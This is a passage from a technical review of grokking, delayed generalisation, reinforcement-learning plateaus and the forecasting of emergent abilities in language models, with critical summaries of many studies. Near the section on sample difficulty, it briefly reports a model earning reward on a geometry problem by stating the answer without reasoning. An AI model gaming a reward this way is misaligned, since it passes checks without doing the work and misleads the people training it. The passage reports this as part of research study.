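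Lv and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from the training loss when the model learned to copy within its training text, because the loss also reflects every other skill. They instead used Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which stabilised after about 2 billion tokens. But that score measures how much earlier text helps the model predict ordinary passages. Finding the right one of 50 random sequences is much harder, so the experiment shows that the model learned an easy form of copying before a hard one.

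### Chaining facts after long overtraining

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a task intermediate between arithmetic and language. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on some of the two-step facts that follow from them, such as the year Barack's wife was born. The transformer had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

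The network got more than 99 per cent of the training facts right after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on unseen two-step facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps. Given the batch size and the number of facts, the network needed about 23 passes through the data to fit it and more than 1,100 to generalise.

The delay depended on the ratio of two-step to single facts in the training data. It was long with 7.2 two-step facts per single fact, but with 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference. Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by circuit efficiency. A memorising network has to store all the single and two-step facts in the training data, which makes 8.2 items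 per single fact at the lower ratio and 19 at the higher one. A network that chains facts stores at most two copies of each single fact at either ratio.

The learned rule applied less widely than these scores suggest. Wang and colleagues had kept 5 per cent of the facts out of every two-step training example, and the network never learned to chain those facts, even after 2 million training steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but the upper layers stored only facts that had been the second step in a training example. On a different task, comparing an attribute such as age between two entities, the network looked up both facts in the same layers. It grokked this task too, and could apply the rule to facts it had never used in a comparison during training.

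In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that share parameters between layers. These networks can learn to chain the held-out facts, but doing so took about a million steps. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both positions, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. When they added questions that used the facts only in the second position, the test curve still looked like grokking, but the network did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the intended rule.

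In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried the approach on real questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had only about one two-step fact for every two single facts, and a small transformer trained on it showed no late jump. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions, which raised the number of two-step facts per single fact to 8 for comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for chains of facts. In the best of three seeds, accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons reached 96 per cent after a late jump, compared with 59 per cent for the same kind of model without the extra data. Accuracy on unfamiliar chains reached only 7 per cent. The result extends grokking to real facts, but the model was still trained on a few thousand short examples, repeated many times.

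### Ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers took ten checkpoints, roughly 120,000 steps apart, and 10,000 training passages each from mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

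Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They chose a threshold for each domain so that 20 to 25 per cent of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. In a robustness check on the chemistry passages, the thresholds ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct token an average probability of 22 per cent, and a loss of 2.0 means 14 per cent. A model that could recite a passage would have a loss near zero. A passage could qualify before the model had trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation.

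Li and colleagues briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it on benchmarks. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a substantial number of passages, and mathematics and code required many more than the other two domains. They then grouped the passages by when the model memorised them, and the benchmark questions by when it began to answer them reliably. A matching program paired the groups of passages and questions most similar in meaning. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages memorised later. The researchers call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups.

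The sorting creates part of this pattern. If a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer reliably at one checkpoint, the group's accuracy must jump there, however gradually the model learns. Li and colleagues also focused on questions that the model eventually got right, and on passages it memorised early, which leave the most time for a later gain. They do not report pairing the groups at random, which would have shown how often such delays arise by chance. The sorting has less effect on the delay across a whole domain, but the length of that delay depends on the memorisation threshold, since a stricter threshold would date memorisation later.

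Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor generalisation without benchmarks. They define a passage's pathway as the list of experts that contributed most to processing it at each layer. One measure counts the edits needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's, and the other tracks how smoothly the choice of experts changes from layer to layer. After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, their pathways kept becoming smoother and more alike. Pathways for mathematics did not become more like those for code, so this was not a general change in how the router behaved.

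Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, while training loss tracked it only weakly or in the wrong direction. However, Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints before accuracy began its sustained rise. Most of their rank correlations are exactly the values that four to six checkpoints would give if the two rankings matched except for one tie. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly. The monitor as described also cannot yet run during training, because deciding which passages count as memorised requires the final checkpoint. The changes in routing do seem real, since they reappeared in a 55-million-parameter model.

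### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training before each test makes it unclear whether OLMoE's gains came from pre-training, and that Li and colleagues had no held-out set. As a substitute for a held-out set, they used BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. From each pair they took the short phrases containing the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

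They trained a 60-million-parameter model with three seeds for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The delay in the table is the number of steps between reaching 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80 per cent on the unexposed ones. The last column shows how many seeds had a significantly longer delay than random splits of the same size.

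| Grammatical contrast | Delay in steps | Seeds with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 100 to 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 300 to 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("students perform") | 300 to 900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular verb forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 500 to 600 | 3 of 3 |
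| Sentences with "there" ("there is soon to be") | 400 to 500 | 3 of 3 |

Muckatira and colleagues report delayed generalisation in five phenomena. They narrowed BLiMP's 67 sets to the six in the table, mainly by removing those that were too easy, too hard or unsuited to the method, and then dropped the one that showed no delay. Models with 35 and 130 million parameters also generally learned the exposed pairs first.

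The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens tend to consist of common words, which a model learns to handle sooner. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared near the end of the 2,000 steps, by which time the model may already have begun to judge the pair correctly.

The model generalised before it had fitted its training text. Its training loss was still falling quickly, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. The model took about twice as long to learn the unexposed irregular verbs as the exposed ones, compared with about fifty times as long in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences, a continuous score, generally rose over the same period as accuracy.

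### Rules that a model learns and then loses

A model can also lose a rule during pre-training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested it on openings such as "Sue cried because". By step 925, the model gave "she" a higher probability than "he" in 94 per cent of held-out cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, though it still correctly favoured "he" after "Tom cried because". The mix of training text had not changed, and the reversal was not visible in the loss curve.

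Li and Sreedhar found that a more common pattern had displaced the rule. In the web text, "he" is more frequent overall, and the model increasingly favoured it regardless of the name. The model kept the rule in none of the web runs, but in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with many examples of the rule.

The two collections differ in many ways, so they also edited the evidence within TinyStories. Changing every "she" after a girl's name to "he" destroyed the rule in all three seeds, while changing 44 per cent of them did not. They then changed "an" to "a" before vowels in increasing proportions, and accuracy on that rule fell steadily:

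| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 49% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

Adding correct examples to the web text did not reverse the loss. The researchers tried up to three times the density found in TinyStories, and no run passed their test for recovery. Concentrating the examples before the collapse usually happens did not work either. The added examples used different names from the test, so the model had to extend the rule to other names to recover.

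Li and Sreedhar registered their predictions in advance. Of these, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The failures included their attempt to calculate how much evidence a rule needs to survive.

Researchers produce ungrokking in the laboratory by shrinking the training set, but in this study the data stayed the same and one pattern replaced another. The model had also learned the rule early, without a long delay after fitting its data, so the study is evidence of forgetting rather than grokking.

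In the public Pythia checkpoints, the pronoun rule appeared early in training at every size tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The smaller models then lost it, while those with 410 million or more parameters kept it. A plot of the finished models alone would make the ability seem to emerge with size, even though the smaller models had it earlier in training.

### Which findings meet the strict definition

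| Study | Sign that the model had fitted its data | What improved later | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99% accuracy on training facts | Unseen combinations of facts | Met |
| Abramov and colleagues | Near-perfect training accuracy | Unfamiliar comparisons, but not chains | Broadly met for comparisons |
| Lv and colleagues | Average loss levels off | Copying random sequences | Not met |
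| Li, Fan and Zhou | Low, stable loss on selected passages | Selected benchmark questions | Not met |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Not met |

The two studies that meet the definition used small, fixed training sets and many passes over them. The three studies of pre-training show that models learn some things before others, which also happens without grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment with repeated sequences, the delay appeared only when the network trained on the same examples repeatedly. Strict grokking is therefore unlikely on text that a model sees once, but it remains possible on text that recurs many times in the training data.

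### Flat loss, repeated data and forecasting

A flat loss curve can mislead forecasters even without strict grokking, because the average loss can level off while some abilities are still improving and others are disappearing. A developer who stops training at a plateau may miss later gains, and a finished model may score lower than it did halfway through training. Testing many checkpoints on separate skills would reveal such changes as they happen, but predicting them is harder. To test the routing measures fairly, researchers would choose the passages in advance and use the measures from one checkpoint to forecast the benchmark scores of the next.

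Repeating scarce text brings pre-training closer to the conditions for strict grokking, because the model can fit particular passages before it learns the rule behind them. But a few repetitions are far from the 1,100 passes that Wang and colleagues' network needed. Repetition also leaves the ratio of two-step to single facts unchanged, and in their experiments that ratio determined how soon the network generalised. More repetition therefore makes memorisation more likely without reducing the storage that the general rule needs relative to memorised answers. New examples that combine the same facts in different ways should shorten the delay before the model generalises, as they did for He and colleagues, and enough of them may eliminate it.

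These predictions come from small networks and invented facts. Researchers could test them in a language model by repeating selected facts at different rates during pre-training, leaving some of their consequences out of the training data, and recording when the model learns each fact and each omitted consequence.

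## Plateaus and jumps in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a model gets some feedback from every token of text, even if it gave the right token almost no probability. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve many models at mathematics and programming. This gives much sparser feedback, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems and has no successful attempt to learn from until it solves one. A long plateau can therefore occur even when every training problem is new.

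### How the training works and why it can stall

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running the model's code against tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and any other attempt earns 0. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

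A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. It weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This happens with the hardest problems, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

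Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.9999^64, or 99.4 per cent, so only about 0.6 per cent of these problems give any signal. The table shows how this share depends on the success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems that give a signal with 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 99.9% |
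| 99% | 47% |

Progress also speeds up as successes become more common. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number controls the success rate p, and training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises p at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². The rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent then takes about 80 times as long as the rise from 1 to 90 per cent. A plot would show a plateau followed by a jump, although p rises continuously. GRPO shortens the plateau by giving rare successes more weight.

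### From no successes to a full pass rate

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The original model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

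Training with a reward only for programs that passed every test made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. When the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from that point, the full pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

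The partial rewards probably helped by making full successes slightly less rare. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5 per cent would have produced about four correct programs. Reusing earlier successes made the jump come sooner, but the model then converged more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump come sooner but made training less stable.

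Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike the networks that grokked modular arithmetic, this model was still failing its training puzzles during the plateau. Its performance jumped as training steps increased, at least partly because successful attempts were scarce.

To study transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The training set had 1,000 basic problems of each of six types. The model could already solve some of these, so it needed no partial rewards. Its full pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70 per cent.

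| Test problems | Full pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same types, basic | 70–85% |
| Same types, easy | 50–75% |
| Same types, medium | 15–50% |
| Same types, hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of the trained types | 60–70% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

The model could combine skills it had practised separately, probably because a program can join pieces of simulation code, but it did not find the new kind of solution that periodic paths require. These results come from the bouncing-ball problems, so they don't show how far the skill learned on the Manufactoria puzzles would transfer.

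### Whether the training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it more precisely, researchers make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

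pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 and lower its pass@256. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

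Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
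|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The original model's successes do not seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 of the hardest solvable problems on another test and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

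Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not give a model abilities that the original lacked. They argued that the original model could already have written the trained model's solutions because it assigned them high probability, but they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than the original at every value of k.

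The Manufactoria result is a counterexample to the general conclusion, since pass@128 rose from zero to 100 per cent. The original model might still have been able to solve such a puzzle on rare occasions. If its success rate had been 1 in 10,000, it would have had about a 28 per cent chance of failing all 12,800 attempts.

Other replies are harder to interpret. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large gains after prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including an average of 15.7 per cent in mathematics, but these are pass@1 results, which both sides expect to improve. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning.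 The teacher may have supplied the missing methods, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on models trained on a stronger model's solutions.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised both, pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On a set of programming-contest problems, adding code to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

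They then compared the strategies that the original and trained models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each response would still be absent from all 16 responses 44 per cent of the time.

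Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. At large k, the score depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. It rises if training makes a rare but correct strategy more common on those problems, and falls if training suppresses one. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a strategy that a model almost never uses counts as an ability. Either way, users benefit when training makes such a strategy reliable.

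### How better steps can unlock whole problems

A model may rarely solve a problem with many steps even if it performs each step fairly well. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right, much as the chance of an exact match is the product of the chances for individual tokens. If training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 0.3 to 0.7, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent, to 0.7^5, or 16.8 per cent. At the lower rate, a model has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, so it may appear unable to solve the problem.

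The researchers tested this with invented symbolic systems, including a coded number line and the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chained problems that a model had failed 128 times before training, 22.6 per cent reached a success rate of at least 12.5 per cent, and those problems averaged 60 per cent. The product of the success rates on individual steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

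This shows that practice on single steps can enable a model to solve longer problems it was not trained on. But more than three quarters of the previously unsolved problems stayed below 12.5 per cent. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had already mastered, so improving average reward does not improve every step.

### How easy problems open the way to harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that can already perform every step perfectly but has to learn which step comes next. The paper proves that a simple transformer can learn short chains of steps from final-answer rewards alone. For chains beyond a critical length, the initial learning signal is exponentially small. Supervised training can still teach these longer chains because it gives feedback on each step.

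Training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this obstacle. Suppose practice on short chains raises the model's chance of getting each step right to 90 per cent. The model will then complete 35 per cent of ten-step chains, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from, but only 0.02 per cent of 80-step chains. If the training set also contains chains of 20 and 40 steps, learning each length makes the next one easier. Without these intermediate chains, the model may spend a long time on a plateau before it makes progress on the longest ones.

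In the theory, small ratios between neighbouring lengths produce steady progress, and large ratios produce plateaus followed by jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a full range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from easy to hard problems. With large gaps in the range, they improved on the longer numbers only after a delay, or not at all.

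The intermediate problems must also require a related method. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of practice puzzles of similar difficulty before the colour-sequence family. Practice on matching patterns led to near-complete mastery, but practice on comparing numbers did not.

When a model rarely solves a problem, rewarding its few correct answers can also reinforce a bad method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that earned a reward on a geometry problem by stating the answer without any reasoning. In the paper's experiments, problems of medium difficulty produced the largest gains, and training on easy and medium problems worked better than using the full dataset. Training on a single hard problem sometimes improved the model and sometimes made it worse. A sudden rise in reward on a hard problem therefore does not by itself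 show that the model has learned a useful method.

### Smooth curves for average performance

Averages over many problems can be much more regular. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance changes with reinforcement-learning compute. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They fitted an S-shaped curve:

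R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate after compute C, R0 is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 20 per cent of its gain at half of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid and 80 per cent at twice C_mid. With the same B, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10 per cent.

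Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The later results closely followed both curves. The estimated ceiling for the smaller model was 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02, estimated from three repeated runs.

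The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a short comparison could favour a method that does worse with more compute.

These forecasts only extend compute by a factor of two to three, for a fixed model and problems similar to those in training. Khatri and colleagues also usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it less stable, so the curves provide little evidence about an early plateau.

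Cheng and colleagues tested similar forecasts on other kinds of problem. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning. Individual benchmarks were also less stable than their average. An S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early data almost equally well. Later, one of the two runs followed the straight line more closely and the other levelled off, so the early fit could not show whether a ceiling was near.

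### Where the jumps and the smooth averages agree

On Khatri and colleagues' test, a problem that goes from never solved to always solved raises the average by only 0.1 percentage points. Many such jumps at different times could add up to the paper's smooth curve, as in the quantization model of pre-training, but so could gradual gains on each problem.

An average score can still jump if its problems depend on the same missing skill. The bouncing-ball score covered 6,000 training problems of six types, yet it rose sharply near step 200, probably because the problems share much of the same simulation code. How smoothly an average rises therefore depends on the variety of its problems as well as their number. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward rose quickly and then slowly in three very different systems, including a 1.5-billion-parameter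 language model, when each was trained on many problems. It also notes that the curves can look quite different when a model trains on only a few problems.

A smooth forecast of the average helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it doesn't show which unsolved problems the model will learn next. Partial credit doesn't reliably predict this either. In another Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, much as it had in the colour-sequence family, but the model never produced a fully correct program.

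## Tests of forecasting large models from small ones

The reinforcement-learning forecasts extrapolated compute by a factor of two or three. Pre-training forecasts have extrapolated much further, in one case by a factor of ten thousand. A curve that fits every existing model can still mispredict the next one, so a fair test uses only small or early models to make the forecast, then compares it with a larger or later model.

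### Loss and coding in GPT-4

OpenAI made two forecasts while GPT-4 was in training and described them in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The first was for the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 falls on the extrapolated curve, but the company did not report the prediction error as a number.

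The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and was based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

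This method works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can therefore forecast how fast an existing ability improves, but not when a missing one will appear. Even a correct forecast of the average logarithm does not determine the average pass rate. For example, two problems with pass rates of 90 and 0.1 per cent have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 3 per cent each, but the average pass rate is 45 per cent for the first pair and 3 per cent for the second. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity.

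OpenAI also reported results on Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the inverse scaling contest, in which the solved examples can mislead a model into judging a bet by its outcome instead of its odds. Accuracy fell as earlier models got larger but rose with GPT-4, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

### From compute to loss to score

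Many forecasters work in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict loss from compute, then a second curve to predict the score from the loss. The second curve is often S-shaped:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest possible score, L0 is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score changes with loss. Suppose that b is 25 per cent, a is 70 points, k is 20 and L0 is 2.0. A loss of 2.0 then gives a score of 60 per cent, and a loss of 1.95 gives 76 per cent, so an error of 0.05 in the loss predicted in the first step can produce an error of 16 points in the score predicted in the second.

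Predicting task scores from loss is inaccurate even when the loss is known exactly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested S-shaped curves that were given the true loss at each later checkpoint, and their predictions of scores on 66 tasks were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The paper's own neural network, which uses the first 20 per cent of a training run to forecast the rest, was off by 1.99 points. It was trained on runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters and tested on models with up to 12 billion.

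Errors varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the program's forecasts were off by 0.5 points and the S-shaped curve's by 4.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the errors were 5.3 and 6.5 points, little better than the 7.0 from always guessing the average score of the earlier runs. The program needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a large run but not whether to start one.

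### Measuring very low success rates

A small model that fails every question on an ordinary test may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimated such low success rates by sampling answers to each question until one or two were right, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and dividing the successes by the attempts.

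They assumed that the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate as models grow. The success rate for a model with N parameters is then

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

where c and α are positive constants. The table shows an invented example in which the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Success rate | Likely score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
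|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.32% | 0 |
| 1 billion | 5.6% | About 6 |
| 10 billion | 24% | About 24 |

An ordinary test would show nothing until the third model, while repeated sampling would reveal the trend from the first.

To test the method, Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast one with 2.4 billion, which took about 2.6 times as much compute as the next smaller model. They tried fitting one curve to the whole test and a separate curve to each question. For questions the small models could not solve, the question-by-question approach also used the loss on the correct answer.

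| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date questions, second series | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Film titles from emojis, second series | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. The paper's abstract highlights the error of 0.05 per cent, but this is the smallest of the eight and is probably partly due to luck.

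The formula also failed on five of eight tasks with unusual patterns in the prompt, where the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps would not explain this. If each step follows the formula at its own rate, the slowest step increasingly limits the whole answer, and growth slows down. They suggest instead that a model may contain two circuits for the task, and that the one that improves faster with size eventually takes over. A curve based on this idea fitted better, but they did not look for the circuits inside the models. If they are right, small models may show no sign of the faster circuit.

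### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

Repeated sampling doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses drown out small improvements. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used further training on examples of the task, called fine-tuning. Du and colleagues could identify a loss threshold only after models had crossed it. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models cross it earlier, at a higher loss, and that more fine-tuning examples bring it further forward. They described the shift with the formula

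η(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

where η is the threshold loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. To forecast the threshold for an ordinary model, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored close to chance on four tests, then compared its forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were well within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful forecast. The lead in the table is the compute of the first model past the threshold divided by the compute of the strongest model needed for the forecast.

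| Test | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

They counted any forecast within 0.1 of the true loss as a success, which is a generous margin. Under the corrected scaling law, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens needs about nine times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. The comparison is rough because the law describes different models, but it suggests that a forecast could count as successful even if its error in compute was larger than the increase in compute it was forecasting across.

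Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Even Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the programming problems in a test called APPS. The method put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but LLaMA 2 had no model of that size. The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they expect it to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

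### Comparing many public models

Developers release only a few sizes of each model, but researchers can compare models from many developers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They found that three numbers per model, roughly representing general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its three numbers.

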